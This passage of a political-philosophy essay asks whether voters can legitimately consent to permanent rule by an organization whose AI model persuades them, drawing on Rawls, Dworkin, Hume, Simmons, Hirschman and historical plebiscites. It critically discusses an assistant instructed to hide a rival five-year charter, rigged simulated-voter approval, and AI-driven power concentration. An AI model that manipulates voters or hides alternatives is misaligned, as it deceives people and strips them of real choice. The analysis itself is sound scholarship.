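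The United States has no general federal disclosure rule. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that Congress passed neither of two labelling bills introduced in 2023. State rules vary, and most states let a campaign's chatbot text voters without disclosing that it is a bot. Since 2019, California has banned people from using a bot online to influence a vote while deceptively hiding that it is a bot. A bot that clearly identifies itself as one complies, even if it does not say who is paying for it.

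### Beyond a label

All of these rules would be more useful to voters if they required disclosure of who instructs the system, what those instructions aim at, and what the system leaves out. The charter's assistant already discloses the first two in general terms. Disclosing the aim matters because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people felt their freedom was threatened much more by a persuasive aim than by the use of AI. Disclosing it may also weaken the persuasion, but perhaps only by making people stubborn. A voter who rejects everything the assistant tells her, including its good arguments, has not judged the charter any better than one who believes it all.

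A voter who knows what the assistant omits can think about it. Suppose the organization has told the assistant never to mention that another group proposes a charter lasting five years. The organization can reveal its ownership and its aim and still win, but it can't tell voters about this instruction without also telling them about the five-year charter. Because the instruction can succeed only if voters don't know about it, Kant's test rules it out even though the organization has superior power.

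An organization that had to list what its assistant leaves out would be tempted to write only that the assistant "may not cover every point of view". The assistant's instructions might not reveal the omissions either, since a model can learn from its training to ignore an alternative that nobody told it to ignore. Disclosure would be more reliable if the charter's opponents wrote the list after comparing the assistant's answers with those of rival assistants, and if the assistant had to show the list to voters whenever the charter came up.

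## What people would agree to under better conditions

If disclosure fails and nobody trusts the 52% vote, one response is to set the vote aside and ask how people would have voted if nobody had interfered with their judgement. This approach, called hypothetical consent, is attractive because the assistant can't change how people would have voted without its influence. But someone has to choose the imagined conditions, and however carefully they choose them, nobody has actually agreed to anything.

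### Choosing without knowing who you are

John Rawls gave the best-known version of this idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society in an "original position", where they don't know their own talents, wealth, tastes or convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the result as a general agreement among free and equal persons, rather than the judgement of one impartial observer. Rawls argued that people in this position would choose the most extensive liberty that everyone can share, and would allow only inequalities that benefit the worst-off.

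The ignorance is meant to remove bias. A farmer who knows he is a farmer can hold out for a charter that insures crops at pensioners' expense, but he can't seek this advantage for himself if he doesn't know whether he is a farmer or a pensioner. Similarly, an employee of the organization couldn't favour her employer if she didn't know who it was. Ignorance would also make some of the assistant's most effective appeals less useful, since a promise of crop insurance is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't know whether she farms.

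Rawls's veil of ignorance would not remove every kind of influence. Rawls lets people in the original position know general facts about economics and human psychology. If an AI assistant has convinced the whole country that elected governments always fail, that belief could pass for a general fact, and people who knew nothing about themselves would still base their choices on it.

### No contract at all

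Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weaker version of a real one. Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know its value, but on Tuesday he finds out that it is valuable. A court can't make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

Hypothetical agreement can still draw attention to a good argument. In another of Dworkin's examples, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One says they should throw the hand in because everybody would have agreed to this rule before the game. Dworkin thinks this only shows that the rule is fair and sensible. If a player could prove that it was not, it wouldn't matter that he would have accepted it before the game.

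Rawls answered that the original position expresses conditions we already accept, or could come to accept after reflection. For example, most people agree that nobody should design a constitution to enrich himself. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends this kind of argument against the charge that the imaginary agreement is only a figure of speech. On her reading of Rawls, principles are just because people would choose them in a fair procedure, and we can only work out what the procedure recommends by asking what they would choose. This hypothetical choice shows that actual people have reason to accept the principles.

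But Stark agrees with Dworkin that hypothetical consent does not justify force. If someone weeds her garden without asking and then demands $25 because she would have agreed to pay it, she owes him nothing, and he may not take it. She calls justified principles "legitimate", but legitimacy in her sense does not give anyone the right to make people obey. So a proof that voters would have approved the charter in the original position would give them a reason to support it, but would not give the organization the right to rule.

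### The unconscious patient

Hypothetical consent seems to be a stronger justification in medicine. A doctor who gives an unconscious patient a blood transfusion can defend it by saying that the patient would have agreed. Dworkin accepts this defense because it concerns what the patient wanted at the time, whereas the owner of the painting is held to a choice he would have made in different circumstances.

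One could still object that the patient's reasons, not her hypothetical consent, justify the transfusion. She would have agreed because she wants to live, and that already seems to be enough. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, replies that the doctor does not need to know her reasons. She might fear death, feel a duty to her family or want to finish a philosophy paper. In each case she would say yes, and this may be what makes the transfusion permissible. He thinks the reply is weaker when we ask what a citizen would accept if rational, because we are then already asking what there is good reason to accept.

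He supports this with two more unconscious patients who would have refused a transfusion, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is afraid of needles. Treating the Christian Scientist seems worse, even if the transfusion would benefit both equally. Her refusal comes from a commitment central to her life, whereas the other patient may see his fear as a nuisance he would like to be rid of.

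Enoch concludes that consent protects both nonalienation, which is living in line with one's deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the final say. Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect nonalienation but never sovereignty. For example, if his daughter refuses to pass him the salt for the sake of his health, none of his deep commitments is at stake, but she has overruled him on something that was his to decide.

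He thinks politics is largely about sovereignty. A dictatorship that suited everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship, and he calls hypothetical-consent accounts of political authority "hopeless". This seems right if approval matters because only the people can transfer their authority, since they can't transfer it through a vote they never cast. If approval matters only as evidence that the charter is acceptable, the case for asking what people would approve under better conditions is much stronger, because well-informed people are more reliable judges than misled ones.

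### Asking a better-informed self

Rawls imagines people with less information than they have, but most other accounts of idealized consent imagine them with more. On these accounts, a voter's idealized consent is what she would agree to if she knew the facts she lacks and reasoned without mistakes. Philosophers developed this method mainly to define what is good for a person. Many ask what the idealized person would want for her actual self, because the two may need different things. For example, a fully informed person has no use for a newspaper, but she might want her less informed self to have one.

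*On the limits of idealized values* mentions several ways to improve a person's judgment: giving them full information, having them vividly imagine the relevant facts, removing their biases, and having them follow a process of argument or negotiation to its end. These could produce different verdicts on the charter. A voter might approve it after vividly imagining losing her home care, but not after spending ten years arguing with its opponents.

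Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, doubts that a single fully informed viewpoint exists. To compare two lives properly, a person would need to know what each is like to live. If she lives them one after the other, the first will affect how she experiences the second. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she has a separate verdict from each and no obvious way to combine them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limitations idealization removes help shape our capacity to value things at all.

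Sam, for example, has used the organization's assistant since childhood and wants only what it can provide. To be fully informed, he would have to know both what it is like never to have wanted anything else and what it is like to run for office and lose, as Ruth did. Nobody can experience Sam's contentment while remembering Ruth's campaigns, because that contentment depends on never having wanted things like political office.

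Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices between very different lives, such as a religious and a secular one, where the life a person chooses shapes what she comes to value. She argues that an ideal adviser who could appreciate every such life might have no stable personality from which to prefer one to another. The adviser may also care about things that the actual person does not. In Norlin's (1995) example, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself who loves chocolate would want it.

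Norlin replies that Rosati has found serious difficulties but has not shown that an ideal adviser is impossible. He also notes that her objections apply only if the adviser must know everything about the options. An adviser who knew as much as the actual person could know would be much more like that person.

This modest version fits the charter quite well. It would require telling a voter about the rival five-year charter and whatever else the assistant left out, and she would remain recognizably herself. But officials could give real voters these facts and hold the vote again, which would produce actual consent. Hypothetical consent is needed mainly when nobody can ask people again, or when the imagined improvements go beyond anything a real person could undergo. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are strongest in the second case.

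### Two ways to improve the same vote

The choice of conditions can determine whether people would agree, even if every condition looks reasonable. Suppose the organization has a 90% chance of governing well and a 10% chance of governing badly, and will govern the same way for as long as it rules. Voters value permanent good government at +10, permanent bad government at −200 and the present system at 0.

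One sensible way to improve the voters is to have them reason carefully from the evidence available on the day, without knowing their own place in society. They would then value the charter at 9 points for the chance of good government minus 20 for the chance of bad government, or −11, and reject it. Rawls's cautious choosers would also reject it because they would worry most about the worst outcome.

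Another way is to give voters all the facts, including how the organization will actually govern.

| Imagined voters | Value of the charter | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, but uncertain how the organization will govern | −11 | Reject |
| Fully informed, and it will govern well | +10 | Approve |
| Fully informed, and it will govern badly | −200 | Reject |

There is a 90% chance that fully informed voters would approve a charter that careful voters would unanimously reject. Dworkin's discussion of betting explains why. Betting on a longshot that wins was in the gambler's actual interest, but it may still have been a silly bet when he made it. Real voters have to decide whether to take the risk of adopting the charter, while fully informed voters would already know whether it will turn out well.

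The organization would presumably prefer to consult hypothetical voters with full information, and its opponents would prefer ones who are careful but uncertain. Each could say that its method respects the voters' judgement. For an irreversible decision, the uncertain voters seem the better guide, because they face the same choice as actual people. But this is an argument about how to handle risk, and we have to settle it before we know what the hypothetical voters would say, so we can't use their answers to settle it.

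### Extrapolating everyone's wishes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent machine should carry out this kind of idealization for all of humanity. He begins with a person who wants a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. She chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense she wants box A, but what Yudkowsky calls her "volition" is for box B, because she would choose it if she knew where the diamond was.

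The machine would first predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would also assume that they had grown up further together, so that their views could develop through contact with each other. It would then act only on wishes that these extrapolated people shared. Yudkowsky wanted the method of extrapolation to be one that people would endorse. He also wanted to stop the machine's programmers from imposing their values on everyone, and to give people less reason to fight over who controls it.

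He expected the extrapolation to be unreliable in some cases. The predictions might vary widely, or the extrapolated person might be undecided. She might have changed so much that she could hardly explain her wishes to her present self, which is close to Rosati's worry. He therefore wanted the machine to need much stronger agreement to do something than to refrain from it.

Yudkowsky later said that the essay had confused two questions, how such a machine should start and what sort of world would be good to live in. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he called the approach unworkable for a first attempt at advanced AI, because people's real values are too complex to specify correctly the first time. These are mainly doubts about whether anyone can build the machine safely. Enoch's objection would remain even if the machine worked perfectly, because people would be governed by wishes they had never expressed,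 and their actual votes could not overrule the prediction.

### Simulated voters

Language models offer a more modest way to find out what people would say. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. The simulated answers matched the real ones about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers only about 81% of the time, so the simulations were roughly 85% as accurate as the participants at reproducing those answers.

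A larger set of tests in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their "digital twins" in 19 studies. The twins were about 75% accurate, but simulations based only on demographic information did just as well. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's actual answers was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. The twins also did worse on political questions than on social or personality questions. AI models have improved a great deal since both projects, so current simulations may be more accurate.

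A simulation that is right about roughly 75% of voters can still predict the wrong winner. Suppose 46% of voters support the charter, and the simulation is right about 80% of the supporters and 70% of the opponents. It correctly counts 36.8% of all voters as supporters and wrongly counts another 16.2%, so it reports 53% support. If it were right about 75% of each group, it would report 48%. It therefore matters as much whether the errors favour one side as how many there are.

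Even perfect simulations would have a more basic problem. Researchers test simulations by comparing their answers with what people really say. If the assistant has already influenced those people, an accurate simulation will reproduce the influence, and the simulated vote will be no better than the real one. A simulation that corrects for the influence has to depart from what people say, so researchers have no real answers to check it against. A good score on ordinary surveys doesn't show that a model can predict how a pensioner would have voted if she had never used the assistant.

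This gives a ruler a new way to produce approval. If the organization ran the simulation, it would choose the interviews, the facts to add and which of the voters' beliefs to count as mistakes. For example, it could treat distrust of the organization as a bias and remove it. Because simulated votes are easy to repeat, the organization could also try a thousand reasonable-looking sets of conditions and publish one under which the charter passed.

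Bernard Williams's principle discounts acceptance that a ruler's power produced, and computed acceptance seems to deserve even less weight. The assistant had to change the minds of real people, who could argue with it or switch it off, whereas simulated voters cannot object to how they are simulated. Having an independent body do the calculation would remove the organization's control, but that body would still have to choose the conditions, and its answer would still be only a prediction.

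### Refusing without authorizing

Hypothetical consent may be better suited to rejecting a ruler than to authorizing one. Stark argues that political principles must be justified before anyone can be obliged to obey them, but that justification alone doesn't create the obligation. So if people would refuse the charter under fair conditions, that counts against the organization's right to rule, even though their agreement would not have established that right. Yudkowsky similarly prefers to require more agreement before acting than before refraining from action.

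Enoch's salt example suggests an objection. If 52% of voters really approved the charter, overruling them because they would have refused it under better conditions looks like the daughter's behaviour at dinner. The objection is serious if most of them understood what they were approving. It is weaker if the charter is permanent, because a rejection could be reversed later but an approval could not.

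Opponents of almost any government could also challenge its legitimacy by choosing conditions under which people would reject it. A hypothetical refusal should therefore count heavily only if people would refuse under every plausible set of conditions. In the example above, they would not always refuse the charter, because fully informed voters would approve it if the organization was going to govern well.

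The result changes if voters can also choose a renewable charter, which offers the same services but lets them remove the organization after five years. Suppose five years of bad government loses voters 20 points, compared with 200 under the permanent charter. For careful but uncertain voters, the renewable charter is worth 9 minus 2, or +7, while the permanent one is worth −11. Fully informed voters who know that the organization will govern well would value both charters at +10, since they would keep renewing the shorter one. Those who know that it will govern badly would reject both, valuing the renewable charter at −20 and the permanent one at −200.

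The permanent charter is therefore never the better option, assuming that the vote in five years would be free, that the organization would leave if it lost, and that regular votes would have no downsides. Someone who thinks a government needs decades of security to plan well might still prefer permanence. But we can argue for refusing permanent authority without choosing between the careful voters and the fully informed ones, a choice we would have to make to argue for refusing the organization altogether.

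## Whether staying counts as agreeing when nobody can leave

A permanent charter will outlive everyone who voted on it. People who come of age after the vote will never have agreed to the organization's authority, and the 48% who voted against it have not agreed either. The organization could reply that all of them agree by staying in the country and using its services. This is an appeal to tacit consent, which requires that people be able to leave or refuse the services. A dominant AI system could gradually remove those options.

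### From Athens to Hume's ship

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is awaiting execution and his friend Crito urges him to escape. In *The Speech of the Laws*, a passage from the dialogue, Socrates imagines how the laws of Athens would answer. They would say that any Athenian who has come of age and seen how the city works may take his property and go wherever he likes. If he stays, he has implicitly agreed to obey the city or persuade it that it is wrong. They would add that Socrates had seventy years to leave, often praised the governments of Sparta and Crete, and could have proposed banishment at his trial.

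These details make the argument stronger than most later versions, because Socrates had somewhere to go and could take his goods with him. The laws also argue that he should obey because they brought him up and educated him. Bernard Williams's critical theory principle suggests that this upbringing counts against the argument, since the city may have produced the contentment that the laws cite.

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that anyone who owns land, takes a lodging for a week or merely travels on the highway tacitly consents to obey the government's laws. This obligation ends when the person gives up the land or leaves. They may then join another commonwealth or help to found a new one anywhere that is "free and unpossessed". Such places supposedly existed in Locke's day, but there are hardly any now.

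Hume replies in *Of the Original Contract* that staying can imply consent only if a person thinks allegiance is his choice, and most people believe they were born owing it. He adds that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot freely choose to leave. Hume likens saying that the peasant consents by staying to saying that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's rule by remaining, when he could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning.

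Hume also imagines a usurper who keeps such strict order for a dozen years that nobody even murmurs against him. If staying is consent, his subjects have consented, although they hate him and rejoice when their old prince returns. People who cannot leave will stay whoever rules them, so their staying is not evidence that they consented to either the usurper or the prince.

### When silence means yes

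Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, thinks tacit consent is real but much rarer than Locke supposed. In his example, a company's chairman announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. The directors consent by saying nothing.

The directors' silence counts as consent because they know that the chairman is asking for it, know how and by when to object, and have a reasonable amount of time to do so. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and must not have terrible consequences. Silence would not count if a director could object only by performing a back handspring, or if the chairman were also the local magistrate and jailed anyone who objected. It would still count if a director kept quiet for fear of losing a lift to the station.

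Residence usually fails to count as consent because nobody presents it as a choice. A government could correct this by telling all citizens at eighteen that staying for another year will count as agreement. The political theorist Joseph Tussman thought that such a clear choice would make residence count as consent, however unpleasant emigrating was. Simmons doubts this, because most people value their home, family and friends above everything else and can't take them along. Leaving may be a disaster for them even if the government pays the fares of those who are poor.

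Voting is not generally a sign of consent either. John Plamenatz held that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons objects that many people vote without intending to consent to anything. They may approve of a candidate, but consent requires an act that gives someone a right, and approval is only an attitude. The charter ballot is unusual because it asks people outright to approve the organization's authority, so a yes vote is actual consent. On Plamenatz's view, people who voted no would have consented as well. Elsewhere he counted abstaining as a kind of consent too, which would leave the charter's opponents with no way to refuse.

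People who use a public service are not normally agreeing to be governed. Simmons thinks they may owe something out of fairness or gratitude, but only if they accepted the benefit rather than merely receiving it. If a mad doctor kidnaps someone and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer, the victim has benefited without accepting anything. A patient who books an appointment through the organization's assistant has accepted its help, since she made an effort to get it, but nothing in the booking suggests that she agreed to be governed.

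### Wanting to stay

Most philosophers now reject consent by residence, but Puryear (2019) defends it in *Consent by Residence*. He describes a port terminal in Barbados where a sign said that anyone who entered consented to a search. He went in only to reach the city but thinks he still consented, so he concludes that consent doesn't require an intention to consent. He also thinks people can consent without knowing it, as long as they should have known. He argues that travellers realize they submit to a country's laws by entering it, so they should realize they also submit to their own country's laws by staying there.

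Puryear borrows an example from Locke in which a man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and stays willingly even though he couldn't have left. Puryear thinks most residents of liberal democracies are like this man. He guesses that fewer than 10% of Americans would rather live elsewhere and stay only because they have to.

The locked room shows that a person can stay willingly without an exit, but not that he has agreed to obey whoever locked the door. Puryear distinguishes wanting to remain in a country from accepting its government's authority, and a grandmother who stays to be near her family may want to remain without accepting that authority. The sign in Barbados worked because the authorities already had the right to set conditions for entering the terminal, but consent was supposed to establish whether the organization has the right to set conditions for living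 in one's own home.

Puryear also concedes that if someone had brainwashed the man into wanting to stay, his staying would not be voluntary. He thinks patriotic schooling is much milder than brainwashing because it leaves people able to recognize oppression as a reason to flee. This is plausible for present-day democracies. But his theory treats staying as voluntary when people cannot leave only if they want to stay, and the organization's assistant might also change what they want.

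Two other approaches make tacit consent easier to defend. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke as treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that evidence can rebut. Closed borders would presumably be good evidence against it. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, not as residence, so it no longer matters that Hume's peasant cannot afford to leave. Hume's usurper would still be a problem, so the absence of dissent could count as consent only where people can dissent safely. Few would feel safe if their complaints passed through the ruler's AI assistant.

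### Exit and voice

Being able to leave protects people even if staying does not show that they agree. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a failing organization, which he called exit, and complaining or trying to change it from within, which he called voice.

Exit can restrain a ruler even if only a few people would leave. Suppose the organization collects £100 a year from each resident. If raising the charge to £105 would make 5% of residents leave, revenue would fall to £99.75 per original resident, so the organization does better to keep the old charge. The other 95% benefit even though they would not have left. Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), notes that Montesquieu and Adam Smith welcomed movable wealth as a restraint on arbitrary rule and taxation.

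This protection disappears if the ruler can tell who is about to leave. An organization whose assistant talks with everyone could charge £100 to the 5% who are about to leave and £105 to everyone else, collecting an average of £104.75 per resident without losing anyone.

Exit can also weaken voice. Lowenstein (2025) recounts Hirschman's observation that Nigeria's railways performed badly without provoking much demand for reform, because the most dissatisfied freight customers had switched to private truckers. Lowenstein adds that Cuba has tolerated some emigration to reduce the potential for unrest. But Hirschman thought voice also needed the possibility of exit, however remote, so forcing an opposition's angriest members to stay may not make it stronger. Business partners, for example, take each other's complaints more seriously when either could leave.

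### How the alternatives could close

Voice also depends on the ruler needing something from the people who complain. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this need and concentrate power without a coup. She compares future AI systems to tens of millions of efficient workers who never stop, and whom a company can copy whenever it has the computing power. Invading a country or running a huge company today requires the cooperation of many people, who can refuse, but a strike would not be a threat if AI could do nearly all work.

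In the possible future Hadshar describes, elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best handouts, and they accept this arrangement because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Hadshar says she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving.

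She also expects people to rely on AI because events will move too fast to follow without it. Dependence on one provider could grow just as undramatically. A clinic that takes bookings by telephone and through the assistant might close the telephone line because few people use it. Employers might then accept applications only through the assistant, and banks might later require it too. Each change would save money, and nobody would ask people whether they agree to depend on the organization. Simmons requires a definite period for refusing, with a clear end, but here the last practical chance to refuse could pass without anyone noticing.

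His conditions fail in different ways as the alternatives disappear:

| Situation | Do people know they have a choice? | Have they a way and time to refuse? | Can they bear the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival systems are easy to use | Only if someone tells them | Yes, once they know | Yes |
| Rivals exist, but work and public services require the dominant system | Only if someone tells them | Only on paper | No |
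| One system governs everywhere | Perhaps not | No | There is nothing to refuse in favour of |

As long as rival assistants are easy to use, a clear notice like the one in Barbados could give people the knowledge they lack. Even then, people who kept using the assistant would most naturally be agreeing to the rules of a service. If the charter is in force, someone who switches to a rival still lives under the organization's authority.

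A notice does not make consent free once people need the dominant AI system for work and public services. A voter can read the notice, understand it and press "refuse", but she may then lose her job and access to her doctor. Her position is much like that of Hume's peasant, who has no free choice to leave his country because he is poor and knows no foreign language.

If one system governs everywhere, people have no way to refuse it. Emigrating would only move them to another part of the same system, so residence would not count as consent even for Locke, who assumed that people could go elsewhere. Those born into it may never have imagined an alternative, or they may have resigned themselves to it by deciding that what they can't have isn't worth wanting.

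Hadshar points out that a single global power would also have no rivals like those that conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. Several powers might produce the same stagnation by having AI enforce a permanent agreement to divide the world between them, though she is unsure whether this will be technically possible.

### Keeping a way out

A legal right to live without the system would make it easier to refuse. Public services would have to keep paper forms, telephone lines and human clerks. The right would help little if the assistant could find a cancer patient an appointment in three days and the clerk took three months. The organization would also have to enforce the right against itself, a weakness of any right that depends on a ruler with permanent authority.

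Portable data would let people take their medical records and conversation history to another provider. This would make refusing easier where rivals are already usable. It would help much less if someone's clinic accepts bookings only from the dominant assistant, unless the law also requires clinics and employers to deal with any assistant a person chooses. Where one system governs everywhere, there is no other provider to receive the data.

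Of these remedies, only protected communities, where the organization has no authority, would give people somewhere to go in that last situation. But Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's warning that the people who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to provide limited exits for their critics. In the earlier example, suppose the communities have room for only 1% of the population. The organization can then raise its charge to £105, lose that 1%, and still collect £103.95 per original resident. It would also get rid of some of its most determined opponents. To restrain the organization, the communities would need room for everyone who wanted to come, and even then people would have to leave their friends behind.

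Small communities could still be valuable because they might contain the only people left whom investigators could compare with the assistant's users. But somebody would have to protect these communities, and a force able to keep the organization out might itself be dangerous. Hadshar warns that safeguards against one powerful group can strengthen another.

### No existing state passes either

The organization could answer that existing states also fail Simmons's conditions. Simmons agrees, concluding that consent binds only a tiny minority of citizens in most modern states. In a later work that Puryear quotes, he adds that everyone has to live in some state and that all states make the same core demands. With respect to those demands, people already live under something like a single system.

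The organization's claim to tacit consent may be no worse than France's, but France's claim fails too. French citizens can still move to Belgium or vote their government out, and knowing this restrains the government, whether or not these options amount to consent. People could neither leave nor replace an organization with permanent authority everywhere, so it would lack this restraint as well as consent.

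An ordinary state can also appeal to fairness. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls argued that people who benefit when others restrain themselves under shared rules should accept the same restraint. This could explain why people should pay taxes they never agreed to. But Hart held that people owe this duty to the fellow citizens who have kept the rules, so it is not obvious that they owe the organization anything. If machines did most of the work, fewer of the benefits would come from anyone's sacrifice, which would also weaken the argument from fairness.

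## What rulers controlled in past plebiscites

A ruler who wants better evidence of consent than people staying in the country can hold a plebiscite, a popular vote on the ruler's own power or acts. Napoleon I, Napoleon III, Hitler and Chile's General Pinochet all did this. They nearly always won, because a ruler can control the timing of the vote, the question, what happens if the answer is no, who may vote, what voters hear, whether their ballots are secret and who counts them. A ruler who can also change what voters believe may not need most of these other controls.

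### The date, the question and the alternative

In many plebiscites, people vote on whether to approve something that has already happened. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, the elected president of France, overthrew the constitution on 2 December 1851 and held a vote less than three weeks later on whether to maintain his authority and let him write a new constitution. 92% voted yes. He had promised to hand power to a new assembly if he lost, but troops had already crushed resistance to his coup, so voters could rely only on his promise. He said afterwards that more than seven million votes had absolved him.

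In August 1934, Hitler held a vote on merging the offices of president and chancellor under him. His cabinet had already merged them by law, and soldiers had already sworn an oath to him personally. About 90% of the valid votes were in favor.

In March 1938 the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, tried to use the timing of a vote against Hitler. He gave four days' notice of a vote on Austrian independence and set the minimum voting age at 24, which would have kept out many young Nazis. Hitler forced him to cancel it, sent in troops and held his own vote on 10 April, after Germany had annexed Austria. Officials reported 99.7% approval in Austria. A single mark on the ballot approved both the annexation and Hitler's list of candidates for parliament, so an Austrian who wanted union with Germany but not a Nazi parliament could not vote for one without the other.

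In Crimea, Russian forces took control in late February 2014, and the local authorities twice brought forward a vote on the region's status, from 25 May to 16 March. Voters could choose to join Russia or to restore Crimea's 1992 constitution within Ukraine, but not to keep the existing arrangement. The official result was 97% for joining Russia. The charter's ballot also leaves out an option, though the fault is milder, since people can vote for the status quo but not for a charter that expires.

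### Voters, newspapers and ballot papers

Rulers can gain by adding voters as well as by removing them. In 1850 the French parliament took the vote away from about 30% of the electorate, and Louis-Napoleon later restored it on the day of his coup. This democratic reform also helped him pose as the people's defender against parliament.

A year later he held another vote, on making himself emperor. By then the number of registered voters in Paris had fallen from 291,795 to 221,793. Officials had orders to remove the dead and people with convictions, so some of the drop was routine. In Toulouse the register shrank by about 3,800 names, while the number of "no" votes fell by about 4,800. Even if every person removed had been an opponent, something else must have discouraged or won over about 1,000 other opponents.

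Napoleon I restricted what voters could read. According to Napoléon & Empire's *Napoleonic Timeline*, an order of 17 January 1800 closed 60 of the 73 political newspapers in Paris and banned new ones. The results of the plebiscite on his constitution came out the following month. By the time of the 1851 plebiscite, most opposition newspapers had disappeared and about a third of the country was under martial law. Officials handed out printed yes ballots, while opponents often had to supply their own. Oxford University Press' *Subversive voting, or how the French spoil their ballot papers* (2015) describes a voter in Dijon who used a picture celebrating the republic as a no ballot.

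The design of a ballot can also show voters which answer the ruler expects. The German ballot of 1938 had a large circle for yes and a small one for no. On Chile's 1978 ballot, yes appeared beside the national flag and no beside a black rectangle. The text voters had to accept or reject began by mentioning "international aggression" against Chile.

In 1802, when Napoleon asked to become consul for life, people voted by signing public registers. Only 8,374 of nearly 3.7 million signed against him. His nephew also planned to use registers, but switched to a secret ballot after advisers warned that the pressure on voters would be too obvious. The armed forces had already started voting openly, but about 11% of soldiers' votes and 24% of sailors' votes were against him, compared with 8% in the country as a whole. Public voting therefore can't fully explain such lopsided results.

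Ballots in Germany's 1934 plebiscite were secret by law, but storm troopers stood at polling stations and many voters feared that officials could trace their papers. More than four million people still voted no.

### The count

The official figures for France's 1800 plebiscite were 3,011,007 votes for the constitution and 1,562 against. In 1972 the historian Claude Langlois showed that the interior minister, Napoleon's brother Lucien, had inflated them, and that only about 1.55 million people had voted yes. The constitution would have won more than 99% of the vote either way. But the extra votes raised reported turnout from about 24% to 46%, which hid how few voters had responded to the new regime's appeal for support.

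Rulers can get a similar result openly by choosing the counting rules. In 1801 the Batavian Republic, a Dutch state under French influence, held a vote on a new constitution and counted abstentions as yes votes. By that count, the constitution passed with 87%, despite 52,219 votes against it. This crude form of tacit consent helps rulers most when people are too frightened or indifferent to vote.

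Control over a plebiscite doesn't show that the ruler would have lost a fair one. The republican novelist George Sand wrote in 1852 that terror and slander had preceded the December 1851 vote, but that the people would have voted the same way without them. Later research has found little forgery in the count, and the support in many rural areas seems to have been real. But if Sand was right, Louis-Napoleon destroyed the best evidence in his own favour, because nobody can now tell how many of his seven million votes he would have won against free opponents.

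### Two votes that rulers lost

Uruguay's armed forces had ruled for seven years when they asked voters to approve a constitution in November 1980. It would have given them a lasting role in government and weakened parliament and the parties. They censored the press and barred opposition leaders from politics, and they expected to win. But they allowed a televised debate two weeks before the vote between two opponents of the constitution and two of its defenders.

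Turnout was 87%, and about 57% voted no. The generals published and accepted the result. They stayed in power until 1985, but they had to give up their constitution and begin negotiating a return to elections.

In Chile, Pinochet won a vote on a new constitution in September 1980 with about two-thirds in favour. It kept him in power for another eight years and then required a vote on a single candidate chosen by the heads of the armed forces and police. They chose him. On 5 October 1988, 56% voted against giving him another eight years. The same man ran both votes, but under very different conditions:

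| Condition | Chile, 1980 | Chile, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| If the no side won | Military rule with no date for ending it | An open presidential election the next year |
| Who could vote | Adults with identity papers, with no electoral register | 7.4 million people on a new register |
| Opposition on television | Almost none | 15 minutes a night for 27 nights |
| Blank ballots | Officials counted them as yes | Officials counted them separately |
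| Checks on the count | No independent count | Opposition observers and parallel counts |

Chile created the register partly because its Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 1985 that the coming vote required a proper electoral court, even though the Tribunal's members owed their places to the regime. Registration opened in 1987, and the opposition persuaded many people who expected Pinochet to steal the vote to sign up anyway. About nine in ten eligible adults registered, and nearly 98% of those voted. The register made it much harder to invent voters or let supporters vote twice.

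Television gave opponents an audience that Pinochet had denied them for 15 years. Their broadcasts aired late in the evening, at the same time as his, and were cheerful, with a song promising that happiness was on its way. Viewers could also see how many other people were willing to oppose him in public.

On the night of the vote, the government announced early results that put Pinochet ahead, then delayed the rest. But opposition observers had collected figures from polling stations across the country that showed he had lost. Shortly after midnight, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters outside the presidential palace that the no side had won. Matthei later said that Pinochet then asked the other commanders for emergency powers and that they refused.

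These conditions are hard to rank by importance because each made the others more effective. An honest count would not have helped much if opponents had been too afraid to register. Matthei might have kept quiet if nobody else had known the figures.

### Why rulers take the risk

Pinochet lost Chile's 1988 plebiscite, in which he was the only candidate. Penadés and Velasco (2023), in *The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival*, call this case iconic but misleading, because dictators almost never lose such votes. They report that more than 41% of the regimes that the political scientist Barbara Geddes and her colleagues class as authoritarian held at least one referendum. In their data for 1946 to 2008, regimes that held one had about a 27% lower risk of ending, and by another estimate lasted about 46% longer.

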